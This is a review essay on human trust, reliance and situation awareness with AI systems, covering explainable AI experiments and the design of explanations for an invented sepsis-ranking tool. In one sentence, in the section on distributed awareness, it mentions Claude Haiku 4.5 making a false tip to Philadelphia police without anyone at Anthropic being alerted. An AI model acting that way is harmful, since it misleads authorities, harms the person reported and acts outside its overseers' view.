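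People may also accept an explanation because it is phrased as a reason. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues introduced the term "placebic" information for something that takes the place of a reason without giving one, such as "we declined your application because of the outcome of our assessment". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that they found people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is small, and that they proposed people consider an explanation carefully only if something prompts them to. This could explain why explanations raise agreement in experiments where a mistake costs a few cents. It is less clear that a placebic explanation would satisfy a doctor deciding whether to operate.

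Explanations can make a system less persuasive. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The paper suggests that the full explanations may have been too long or complicated. It also cites an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

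### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice, not the fixed weakness in human thinking that these results can suggest. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone checking an explanation of an answer about a passage still has to read the passage.

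Five studies with 731 people tested when explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants used a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. When the maze was easy, they accepted the AI's wrong answers just as often with explanations as without. When it was hard, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced it more. People also over-relied less when they were paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the task was harder.

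Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of five, each mistake costs the user 50 cents, and checking always reveals a mistake that she can then correct. Checking saves her 10 cents per case on average. If she values the effort of checking at 15 cents, she will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort to 12 cents changes nothing, while one that reduces it to 5 cents makes checking worthwhile. If the AI then improves until it is wrong in only one case out of fifty, checking saves just 1 cent per case, and she should stop reading even the explanation that reduced the effort to 5 cents. This is a version of Endsley's automation conundrum that doesn't depend on users being careless.

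Mazes suit the argument particularly well because a person can check a proposed route by tracing it, and a wrong route runs into a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review are harder to check. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, the AI may wrongly call it positive and highlight the praise. The explanation then looks much as it would if the answer were correct, and the user has to read the whole review to find the mistake. So an explanation is likely to help people catch errors if it looks different when the answer is wrong and they can see the difference with less effort than the task takes. Otherwise, it is more likely just to make them agree with the AI more often.

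Even when an output is easy to check, users won't check it if they see no reason to. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. Looking up a citation takes little time, and the stakes were high. But the value of checking also depends on how likely the user thinks an error is. If the lawyers didn't know that a language model could invent a case, they would have seen no benefit in looking up the citations. Their mental model would then have lacked this fact, and an explanation of why each case was relevant would probably not have supplied it.

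### Warning users about likely errors

People can use a confidence score to decide which cases to check. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared confidence scores with information about an AI system's strengths and weaknesses. They asked 272 people to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked without AI, and four groups saw predictions from a system that was right 80% of the time.

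| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, getting about one or two more answers right out of 40. Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

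The system was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four in which the extra information gave a warning, by showing a figure below 80%, and four in which it was falsely reassuring. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who saw confidence scores had about 40% lower odds of following a wrong prediction that came with a warning, but nearly three times the odds of following one that came with false reassurance. The figures for similar people had much the same effects. Across all eight errors, neither group followed the AI significantly less than people who saw only its predictions. Both groups scored higher mainly because they accepted correct predictions more often.

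Behzad and colleagues conclude that describing strengths and weaknesses helps people slightly more than confidence scores do. The differences in how often the two groups followed wrong predictions were not statistically significant, so this advantage is only a possibility. The study gives better evidence that people respond to warnings, so the benefit depends on how many of a system's errors come with a warning. The second model, which supplied the figures for similar people, correctly predicted only 66% of the time whether the first would be right.

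People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's answer to a visual question with a confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The visual task was impossible, so they could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time. Its scores were roughly accurate for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. For the fourth group, the scores were reversed, so high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong.

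| Confidence scores | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that translates the AI's stated confidence *c* into the person's estimate *v* of how likely it is to be right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly she responds to differences in confidence. After each answer, she changes both in proportion to her error, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. With the average values for the group whose scores were too high, a typical person who saw a score of 60% would have thought the AI about 70% likely to be right at first and about 32% likely after 50 trials.

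Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, the reversed-score group's estimates hardly depended on the score. People apparently learn more easily that a system's confidence is exaggerated than that it is reversed.

This is encouraging for systems that change, because an update that made the scores too high would mislead people only until they adjusted. But the experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy, and people got feedback after every trial. They also couldn't check the answers themselves, so the study doesn't show how they would have combined the scores with their own judgement.

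Ventura and colleagues tested disclosure under harder conditions, asking 418 people in the UK, most without medical expertise, to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Some had received little information about the system beforehand, and others had seen examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could considerably change the AI's output for the same lesion.

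Only this disclosure of limitations affected how well people's ratings of single cases matched the AI's performance, and only in some analyses. It had no reliable effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire. Ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, which probably explains much of the difference from the experiment with confidence scores. The set of lesions people saw mattered more than what the researchers had told them in advance.

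The study also can't show whether disclosure changes reliance, because participants didn't have to decide what to do about a lesion. Someone might go to a doctor whether they rated the assessment 60% or 80% trustworthy.

### Explanations from language models

In the experiment with law school questions, a person had to write a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A language model can now produce a fluent argument for almost any answer in seconds. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that such text shouldn't count as explanation if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, and calls it "exoplanation".

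For catching errors, it matters more that users can check an explanation than that it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. A user can verify each line of a model's proof for an arithmetic problem, even if the model found the answer some other way. But a user who is told that a restaurant is suitable because the atmosphere is relaxed can't check this before getting there. Experiments on explanations from language models should therefore distinguish reasons that users can check from reasons that only sound good.

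Measuring reliance is also harder with language models, because their output can be partly right. A programmer may keep half of a suggested function and rewrite the rest. She has neither switched to the advice nor resisted it, and the half she kept may contain the only mistake. To use Schemmer's measures, researchers would have to divide the output into claims or decisions and find out what she would have done about each without help.

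### What trust adds once researchers have measured reliance

In the income experiment, the groups behaved differently but didn't differ significantly in how much they said they had trusted the AI's suggestions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire about trust and their intention to believe the AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. The questionnaire evidently measured something related to reliance, but it would be a poor substitute for observing what people did. Researchers who know the right answers and can see which advice people followed don't need a trust score to judge whether those decisions were appropriate.

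People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy may help to predict what they will do next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people to use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, people either accepted the AI's output or acted independently, and their beliefs about its accuracy were the main influence on this choice. They also carried these beliefs into the next task, although it was a different kind of task and the AI's accuracy was different. Someone who rated the AI 10 points more accurate at the end of one task started the next with an expectation 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified.

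Data on how a person has relied on an AI don't show the beliefs that will shape her trust in it on a task she hasn't tried yet. For example, her record of relying on it appropriately for grammar won't show whether she will rely on it too much for travel plans.

Asking about trust can also show why people rely on a system too much. Suppose two users of the wildlife camera accept the same 40 wrong labels, so their reliance scores are identical. One believes the classifier works well at night, and the other knows it doesn't but has no time to check. A warning about night images could help the first user, but the second needs a later deadline or fewer images.

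## The objection that these concepts only relabel what they should explain

Saying that a user accepted wrong labels because she trusted her classifier too much is informative only if "too much trust" means more than "accepted wrong labels". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that much of the vocabulary of human factors fails this test. They call such concepts folk models, borrowing the philosopher Stephen Stich's term for commonsense accounts of why people act as they do. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of people to stop watching automation that has worked well. They make three complaints about folk models:

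- Folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into parts that researchers can measure.
- No observation could show that they are false.
- People stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for.

This objection also applies to situation awareness and trust. Suppose a pilot misses a warning light and an investigator reports that the pilot had lost situation awareness. If the missed light is the only evidence of that loss, the investigator has renamed the event without explaining it.

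### Flach's circle

The psychologist John Flach had already pointed out that two such labels can be used to justify each other. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) recounts a version in which someone says that a pilot lost situation awareness because she was complacent, then cites her loss of situation awareness as evidence that she was complacent.

In *Situation Awareness*, Flach (1995) keeps the concept as a description but rejects it as a cause. "The crew didn't know their altitude" is a useful description because it leads researchers to ask what about the cockpit left them ignorant. "The crew descended too far because they lost situation awareness" sounds like the result of that research and tends to end it. Flach calls this kind of explanation a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer".

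The explanation is no longer circular if researchers can measure complacency without looking at what the pilot missed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this by calculating how often people in a flight simulation should look at each of several tasks, one of which is automated. A pilot is then complacent only if she looks at the automated task less often than she should. Suppose she has so much else to do that the best policy is to check an engine gauge once a minute, and a fault shows on the gauge for 15 seconds. She will miss three out of four faults even if she follows the policy, so an investigator who inferred complacency from the missed faults would be wrong.

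If complacency is measured separately from missed failures, the claim that it causes them can turn out to be false. The claim was false, at least for automation of constant reliability, in a study that Lee and See report, where people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more failures than low scorers. A defender could say that the questionnaire didn't measure real complacency, but the claim becomes circular again if missed failures are the only remaining sign of real complacency.

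### The reply: separate measures and different remedies

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, trust and mental workload against this objection. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, that the three are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be false. They also argued that the concepts help predict performance and point to different remedies.

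The best answer to the objection is that high workload and poor situation awareness need different remedies. An operator who misses a fault because she has too many tasks needs fewer tasks, while one who has time to spare but can't find the relevant number needs a better display. Both miss the fault, but separate measures of workload and awareness can distinguish them. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, measured both while people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. This correlation doesn't prove that the two are distinct, since two names for one thing would correlate perfectly. A better reason to separate them is that people can sometimes improve their awareness by working harder, such as by checking their displays more often.

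The air traffic experiment that Wickens describes answers the complaint that the concept can't be falsified. Researchers measured awareness separately from performance, and the side view might have improved neither. Critics reply that a large literature proves little, because a model of awareness determines which data its supporters collect. That is a fair warning against counting studies, but it doesn't discredit a test that the prediction could have failed.

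Some versions of situation awareness theory still can't be proved wrong. One definition in Stanton, Salmon and Walker's *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* allows that a pilot with good awareness may fly badly because of poor coordination, and that a pilot with minimal awareness may do well because the automation is flying. Both are true, but a researcher who can invoke either after seeing the data can reconcile the theory with any result. To make the theory testable, she has to say beforehand when awareness should affect performance.

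Having several measures can also be a weakness. In *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008), questions about the driving situation and drivers' spoken commentary both detected changes in awareness, but drivers' ratings of their own awareness didn't match. If researchers can choose whichever of the three measures gives the result they expected, the concept becomes harder to refute. Parasuraman and colleagues show that these concepts can be measured independently, which disproves the claim that they are folk models by nature, but a study that doesn't take such measurements is still open to the objection.

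Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study characteristics of performance than uncertain states of mind. Researchers who study reliance largely follow this advice, since they can count how often people resist wrong answers without a theory about what those people were thinking. But a supervisor who understands the situation and one who doesn't may perform almost identically until something goes wrong, so their performance may reveal the difference too late to protect the people on an aircraft.

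### Blaming people for what they didn't know

By 2015, when *Cognition, Technology & Work* published a discussion of situation awareness, Dekker was more concerned with the concept's effect on operators. In 1996, 85% of the reports produced by Australian transport investigators referred to a loss of situation awareness. American investigators used complacency and lost awareness together to explain why a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in an accident that killed 49 people. In a criminal case, the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and so had negligently caused an accident that killed two people.

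Dekker thinks that a loss of situation awareness is only the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. After any accident, someone can find a fact that the operator didn't know. Dekker imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The doctor agrees that accurate awareness is integral to good care. The lawyer ends the questioning once the doctor admits not knowing that the same combination of drugs had caused the patient problems 18 years earlier in another state.

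This argument is convincing for investigations but not for experiments. An investigator picks out the missing fact after learning which one mattered, from thousands that the operator also didn't know and didn't need. With SAGAT, researchers write down before the task begins what a person will need to know. A low SAGAT score also doesn't imply that the person was at fault, since the display may have hidden the answer.

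*Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015) summarises Endsley's reply that the concept helps to diagnose what is wrong with a system's design and doesn't imply blaming the operator. She is right that it doesn't imply blame, but Dekker's complaint is about how prosecutors use it, and researchers' good intentions don't restrain prosecutors. It would help if investigators stopped writing "lost situation awareness" and instead wrote which fact the operator lacked, whether anything displayed it, and whether the operator had time to look.

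Explainable AI could make the problem worse. Suppose a doctor accepts a network's wrong diagnosis of a collapsed lung, even though its heat map highlighted a medical tube instead of the edge of the lung. Once everyone knows the diagnosis was wrong, a lawyer can point out that the evidence was on her screen. But she may have seen a hundred heat maps that day, many of them odd and most accompanying correct results. Each explanation a manufacturer adds is one more thing the doctor can be blamed for missing, whether or not anyone has shown that doctors can use it.

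### Can a system lose awareness?

Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, accept most of Dekker's criticism but want to keep the concept of situation awareness. They argue that systems, rather than individual people, lose it. This is the theory of distributed situation awareness, which Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) set out in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. It defines awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", and that knowledge may be in people's heads or in devices. Researchers who use the theory trace the "transactions" in which information passes between people and equipment, rather than testing what each person knows. They draw a network showing who could get which information and when.

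Salmon and colleagues apply this to a 2007 collision between a lorry and a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, which killed 11 people on the train. Official investigators found no fault with the crossing's warning devices and said that the lorry driver had failed to respond to them in time, for reasons they couldn't determine. Prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him. He had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Salmon and colleagues add that physical features hid the train, that word of earlier near misses had not spread through the organisations involved, and that the risk assessment tool had rated the crossing too low for an early upgrade to full barriers.

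This is a much better explanation than "the driver lost awareness", but the improvement may not come from the theory of distributed awareness, because every item on the list makes sense without saying that the system lost awareness. In place of Flach's circle, Salmon and colleagues argue that a system loses awareness because awareness is an emergent property of systems, and that we know it is emergent because it can't be reduced to individual thinking. That answer would be the same for every accident, so it doesn't explain any of them. They also apply the theory inconsistently. They dismiss the barriers that the authorities later installed at Kerang as an attempt to fix the driver, although they count the earlier lack of barriers among the system's failures.

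The approach is most useful when it reveals work that a test of individuals would miss. *The ironies of human factors* describes anaesthetic teams whose new monitor didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure during heart surgery. Technicians worked around this before each operation by plugging in the cables, labelling the channels and opening a particular window, and staff came to think of the result as the normal screen. SAGAT questions during the operation might have shown that everyone knew the patient's blood pressure, but not that this depended on a setup someone could forget.

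Endsley thinks that information in a display is a source of awareness, not awareness itself. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she objects that if awareness belongs to the system, having the information somewhere in the system would seem to be enough. Supporters of the distributed theory deny this, because they also ask whether the information reached the place where someone needed it. With that clarification, the two sides often give the same advice. For example, both accounts imply that Anthropic needed an alert about Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Endsley's account is that nobody at Anthropic was aware of the tip, while the distributed account is that a transaction was missing between the transcript and a person.

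### "The explanation improved trust and understanding"

Some explainable AI research is circular in a similar way. The hotel review experiment defined trust as the share of predictions that people followed, so its results cannot show that people followed the machine because they trusted it.

Questionnaires can make this problem harder to notice. Imagine a study in which 60 doctors use the network that detects collapsed lungs, half of them with heat maps. Afterwards they fill in one questionnaire about trust and one about understanding, with answers from 1 to 7. The average trust score is 4.3 without heat maps and 5.1 with them, and the average understanding score is 3.9 without and 5.2 with. Doctors who score high on one questionnaire also tend to score high on the other. The researchers report that "the explanation improved trust and understanding", and add that the doctors trusted the network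 more because they understood it better.

| Claim | What the questionnaires support | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation improved understanding | Doctors felt that they understood more | Whether they can predict which new images the network will get wrong |
| The explanation improved trust | Trust rose | Whether their expectations moved closer to the network's actual accuracy |
| They trusted it because they understood it | The two scores rise and fall together | Changing what doctors understand, then seeing whether trust follows |

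In the first two claims, the researchers have only relabelled a feeling as "understanding" and an increase as "improvement". The third claim introduces a circularity. Suppose the trust questionnaire includes "I can predict what the system will do" and the understanding questionnaire includes "I know what to expect from the system". A doctor who agrees with one will almost certainly agree with the other, so part of the correlation comes from asking the same question twice. If a sceptic asks how the researchers know that the doctors understood, and they point to the doctors' greater trust, they have repeated the circle Flach described in different words.

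A prediction test would avoid this circularity because its evidence doesn't depend on what the doctors believe about themselves. The researchers could show them 40 new images, 12 of which the network gets wrong, mostly small collapses in patients lying down, and ask which of the network's results are wrong. If doctors with and without heat maps both find five of the 12 errors, with equally many false alarms, the maps improved only the feeling of understanding. If those with heat maps find nine, they have learned something about the network's error boundary.

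Even then, the researchers wouldn't know that understanding caused the trust. To test this, they could give a third group no heat maps but tell them that the network misses small collapses in patients lying down. If understanding guides trust, these doctors should expect less of the network on such images and about as much as before on the rest. Their overall trust score might well fall, which the original study would have counted as a failure.

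The problem and the remedy are the same for cockpits, which Dekker and Hollnagel were writing about. But with a neural network, it is more tempting just to ask people whether they understand, because there is no known correct account of the network's reasons to check their understanding against.

### When much of the knowledge is in the AI

Distributed awareness looks well suited to AI because it doesn't require all the knowledge to be in people's heads. Stanton and colleagues give the example of the crash of Air France flight 447. The cockpit systems had no current airspeed, and the crew didn't know why the autopilot had disconnected or what to do next. Any useful account of the crash has to include what information the equipment lacked as well as what the pilots didn't know. The same is true of a hospital where a neural network reads the images first.

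But the method works less well on a neural network than on an aircraft. Engineers can list what an aircraft's computers store, such as airspeed and altitude, and trace where each value goes. Nobody can do this for what a neural network has learned. Salmon and colleagues count it as an advantage that they study what passes between people and devices, so they don't need to see inside people's heads. If they studied an AI the same way, through its outputs alone, they could record a transaction accurately and still be wrong about what knowledge it carried. An output such as "collapsed lung, 93%" gives the doctor a conclusion without its grounds, and if a language model adds the grounds in writing, they may not be the ones that produced the answer.

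Suppose the network's internal numbers distinguish patients who are lying down from patients who are standing, but its output doesn't include their position. One could say that the system as a whole has this knowledge. However, the doctor, who is the only one able to order another scan, can't use it. Endsley's objection is stronger here than it was in the cockpit, because a large network may contain a lot of information that never reaches anyone.

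Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing the model of awareness that fits the problem. For AI, this probably means using two, one for the whole system and one for the individual. A map of the whole system can show that nobody receives information about the patient's position, or that the only check on an agent is another AI model that reads the same transcript. It can't show whether the doctor took in the information once it reached her screen, so researchers still have to ask her.

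## Explanation design: what to tell the user, when, and how to test it

Researchers have to work out which information a doctor needs before they can ask whether she took it in. Human factors researchers begin with the user's job, whereas developers may be tempted to begin with the explanations their method can produce. Sanneman and Shah recommend the human factors approach for explainable AI too. A designer first lists what the user needs to know about the system, then revises the list to allow for workload and trust.

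### From goals to information

Endsley and her colleagues developed goal-directed task analysis in aviation. An analyst interviews people who are good at a job and works down from what they are trying to achieve:

1. Choose one role and write down its main goal.
2. Divide that goal into smaller ones.
3. For each smaller goal, list the decisions the person has to make, as questions.
4. For each decision, list the information it needs at all three levels of situation awareness.
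5. Show the result to other people who do the job, and correct it.

The analyst asks what people would ideally know, not what their current screens show. She starts from goals because tasks change with the technology. A doctor with a new computer system may follow different steps but still aims to treat the same illnesses. The method therefore suits systems that learn, since the goals and decisions stay the same when a developer updates the system.

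In this invented example, a hospital has a tool for detecting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and can kill within hours. A neural network uses each patient's vital signs, blood results and notes to estimate the chance of sepsis in the next six hours, and ranks the patients. The developer retrains it every quarter. At night, one doctor covers 60 patients. Her main goal is to treat every case of sepsis early without giving antibiotics to people who don't need them.

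| Smaller goal | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patients who are getting worse | Whom should I see next? | Level 1: each patient's score and the time of the last measurements. Level 2: whether a score rose because the patient is sicker, and whether the tool misjudges patients like this one. Level 3: who will probably get worse before the next round |
| Treat those who have sepsis | Should I give antibiotics now? | Level 1: temperature, blood pressure, blood results, allergies. Level 2: whether another illness explains them. Level 3: what will probably happen if she waits an hour for another result |
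| Avoid missing the others | When should someone check this patient again? | Level 1: which measurements are missing. Level 2: whether a low score reflects good results or absent ones. Level 3: how fast the patient could get worse |

Most of these entries describe the patient, not the AI. A designer who started from the network might have left out the allergies and displayed the network's 20 most influential inputs, which the user doesn't need for any of the three decisions.

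A patient's score can rise even when the patient is no sicker. Suppose the network has learned that doctors order a lactate test, a blood test often used for suspected sepsis, mainly when they are already worried. Ordering the test is then enough to raise the score. The doctor who ordered it sees the patient move up the ranking and takes this as independent support for her suspicion, although her own order caused the rise.

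### Where each piece of information belongs

The analysis doesn't settle when to give the doctor each piece of information, but a rough guide is how long the information stays true. Facts that hold for years can go into the doctor's training, facts that hold until the model is next retrained can go into a notice, and facts that change by the minute have to be on the live display. The reasons for a single score are useful when the doctor doubts it and has time to read them. Patterns that only show up across many patients belong in a review.

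| Place | What it covers for the sepsis tool | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What a score means, that staff's own orders can raise it, and that the developer retrains the tool every quarter | "You order a lactate test and the score rises from 12% to 25%. Nothing else has changed. Is the patient sicker than you thought?" |
| Live display | The ranking, recent trends, the age of each measurement, missing results | With the screen blank: "Which of your top five patients has no blood result from today?" |
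| Explanation on request | Which measurements raised or lowered this score | "The tool ranks this patient second. Does she belong there?" |
| Review afterwards | Cases the tool missed last month, beside similar ones it caught | "Which of these ten new patients will the tool probably miss?" |
| Notice of changes | Groups of patients for whom the latest retraining changed the tool's accuracy | "For which patients should you rely on the score less than you did last month?" |

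The training and review questions test the doctor's mental model, and the one for the live display is a SAGAT question. The question about the patient ranked second measures reliance, but only if researchers ask it about wrong rankings as well as right ones.

Reviews will teach doctors more about the cases the tool misses than about its false alarms, because doctors act on high scores. If a patient scores high, gets antibiotics and never develops sepsis, nobody can tell whether the tool was wrong or the treatment worked. A patient who scores low and then develops sepsis is much easier to classify, although doctors don't fully agree on what counts as sepsis.

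Testing the notice requires questioning doctors before and after the update. Suppose that in March, 25 of every 100 patients with a score above 30% have sepsis, whatever their age. After the April retraining, the figure is still 25 for younger patients but only 15 for those over 75. Researchers could ask doctors in both months to estimate the figure for each age group. A doctor who lowers her estimate to 15 for older patients and keeps it at 25 for younger ones has understood the notice. One who lowers both to 20 has learned only that the tool got worse, and will trust it too little for younger patients and still too much for older ones. A developer who retrains for compatibility should have fewer changes like this to announce.

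### Before, during or after the work

Researchers disagree about how much of this information people can use while they are working, and the National Academies report describes two positions. Endsley argues that systems that learn need more real-time transparency than older automation did, because their users' mental models are more likely to be out of date. The display therefore has to show what users can't predict from memory. Christopher Miller, another human factors researcher, argued in 2021 that people in demanding, time-constrained work have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI, so they have to learn about it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and reviews. The committee left the question open and listed it as a research need.

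Neither position works for everything in the sepsis example. Whoever gives the briefing at the start of the shift can't know that the laboratory will lose a blood sample at 3 a.m. But a doctor can't use a warning symbol on the display without having learned what it means.

The answer probably also depends on how often the system changes. The sepsis tool's network stays the same for three months, so a briefing at the start of the quarter should remain mostly accurate until the end. If the network learned from every new patient, the briefing might be wrong within a week, and Endsley's argument would be stronger. But a display can only show limits that somebody has found, so real-time transparency won't help either if nobody has discovered that the new version misjudges patients over 75. The committee asks for research on how to show people that an AI is near its limits, particularly when the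 AI can't detect those limits itself.

The evidence on workload doesn't support a ban on real-time information. In most of the studies the committee cites, people reported no additional workload when the system was more transparent. A 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues found an increase when the display included uncertainty, but people were also better at taking over from the automation, so the extra effort may have been worth it. Small additions can still have unexpected drawbacks. In a 1990 study by Selcon, people took longer to decide when the system showed high confidence in its recommendations.

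Miller's argument is convincing when applied to reasons, but much less so for facts that people can read at a glance. A doctor can notice a mark beside an old blood result in a second, but needs a minute to read a paragraph about why the network gave more weight to breathing rate than to temperature, and may have 11 other patients to see. Researchers could test the two positions directly by telling half the doctors about the April changes in a briefing, giving the other half a mark beside each affected patient, and counting how many misleading scores each group follows.

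### Workload and expertise

The main advantage of giving explanations on request is that the doctor spends less time reading. If the tool flags 12 patients in a night and each explanation takes 90 seconds to read, reading them all takes 18 minutes. Reading only the explanations for the three flags that surprise her takes four and a half minutes.

But she can only be surprised by patients she looks at. The most dangerous mistake is to rank a sick patient near the bottom of the list, where she has no reason to open an explanation. The designer could alert her to low-ranked patients with missing measurements, but this would add to the number of alerts she gets. According to a review by Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, well-designed alerts can help people detect hazards considerably more often, while poor ones can lead to complacency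 or alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because there are too many alerts.

Which explanations people can use depends on their expertise. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed research on professionals such as doctors and social workers and found that explanations often don't fit the way these experts reason. Many find the explanations frustrating and stop engaging with them. Simkute proposes that designers consider the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time pressure together.

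The thesis also warns of a growing gap between newer staff, who know a lot about AI but less about the job, and older staff, who know a lot about the job but less about AI. On the sepsis ward, a junior doctor may understand what a 30% risk means but not recognise a patient who is about to collapse. A nurse with 20 years' experience may recognise that patient at a glance but read 30% as "probably fine". Calling one a novice and the other an expert would hide what each needs to learn. More detail may not suit experts anyway, since explanations slowed down the experienced players in the Minecraft study.

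### Making people decide first

A designer can also change when the advice appears, without changing the explanation. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" strategies, which are meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation. One required people to decide before they saw what the AI recommended. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reports that these strategies slightly reduced over-reliance, mostly because people disregarded more of the wrong recommendations. Overall performance didn't differ significantly. Participants liked the strategies less than the alternatives, even though the strategies were better at reducing over-reliance.

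A design can reduce over-reliance without visibly improving overall performance if people also reject more good advice, or if the effect is too small to detect in the overall results. Either would make the design less attractive for a hospital, where staff have to make the extra effort every day.

Having the doctor decide first is meant to address her reliance on the AI, but it could also help her situation awareness, because she has to look at the patient's results before she can answer. The Mars landing experiment found a benefit from giving people the underlying facts, but it couldn't show that the benefit came from seeing them first.

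With the sepsis tool, it is hard to have the doctor decide before she sees the ranking, because the ranking is meant to save her from examining everyone. At three minutes each, 60 patients would take her three hours. She could decide about antibiotics first, since that concerns one patient at a time, but her decision would not be independent of the AI because she would already know that the tool had ranked this patient near the top.

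Deciding first probably fits better in the monthly review, where she could judge old cases without their scores, then see where her judgments differed from the tool's and which were right. This would mainly improve her mental model of the tool.

More recent work by Gonzalez and colleagues supports the general aim, concluding that teams do best when people actively question an AI's recommendations. They cite clinical research in which doctors and AI together outperformed either alone when the doctors were trained to question the AI and the system gave evidence for its answers. Because this research combined training with evidence, designers can't use it to determine how much each contributes or whether the order of the steps matters.

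People may object less to extra effort when more is at stake. In simulated firefighting missions with morally sensitive decisions, Verhagen found that people preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. Buçinca and colleagues used a general task with ordinary participants, who had less reason to welcome the extra effort.

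### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller thinks recommendations themselves are part of the problem, because people fix on the recommended answer and stop considering others. He compares two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller says most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and he proposes "evaluative AI", which resembles Prudence.

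The proposal relies on an account of how people explain something surprising. They notice it, think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, and tentatively settle on the most likely. Miller cites research suggesting that experts think of a few likely options by intuition and then check them one by one. A recommendation interrupts this process by supplying one option and the case for it.

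Suppose a patient's blood pressure has dropped and her heart is racing. The usual tool would display a sepsis risk of 62% and the three measurements that raised it most. With evaluative AI, the doctor could choose sepsis and see that a fever supports it while a normal lactate result counts against it. The doctor could also choose internal bleeding and see that the patient's haemoglobin has fallen since yesterday. The usual tool would probably have left out the haemoglobin because it lists only reasons for suspecting sepsis.

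In this example, an ordinary explanation helps the doctor understand the tool's score, while evaluative AI helps her understand the patient. Evaluative AI therefore supports her situation awareness more than her mental model of the tool. Miller also expects it to ease the problem of trust, since there is no recommendation to follow blindly. I think the problem remains, because she still has to decide whether to trust the evidence. If a neural network selects that evidence, the selection may be wrong or incomplete, and she may be less suspicious of a list of facts than of a recommendation.

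Dropping the recommendation works worse when the AI is much more accurate than its user and its errors follow no pattern she can detect, because she has more chances to go wrong with evidence alone. Miller limits the proposal to fairly infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. That rules out the nightly ranking of 60 patients. The decision about antibiotics fits better, at least when the patient is stable enough for the doctor to spend a few minutes on it.

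A doctor who asks only about sepsis will get evidence only about sepsis. Miller allows the tool to suggest a short list of options, which would help, but a list that omits the right diagnosis could mislead her as badly as a wrong recommendation.

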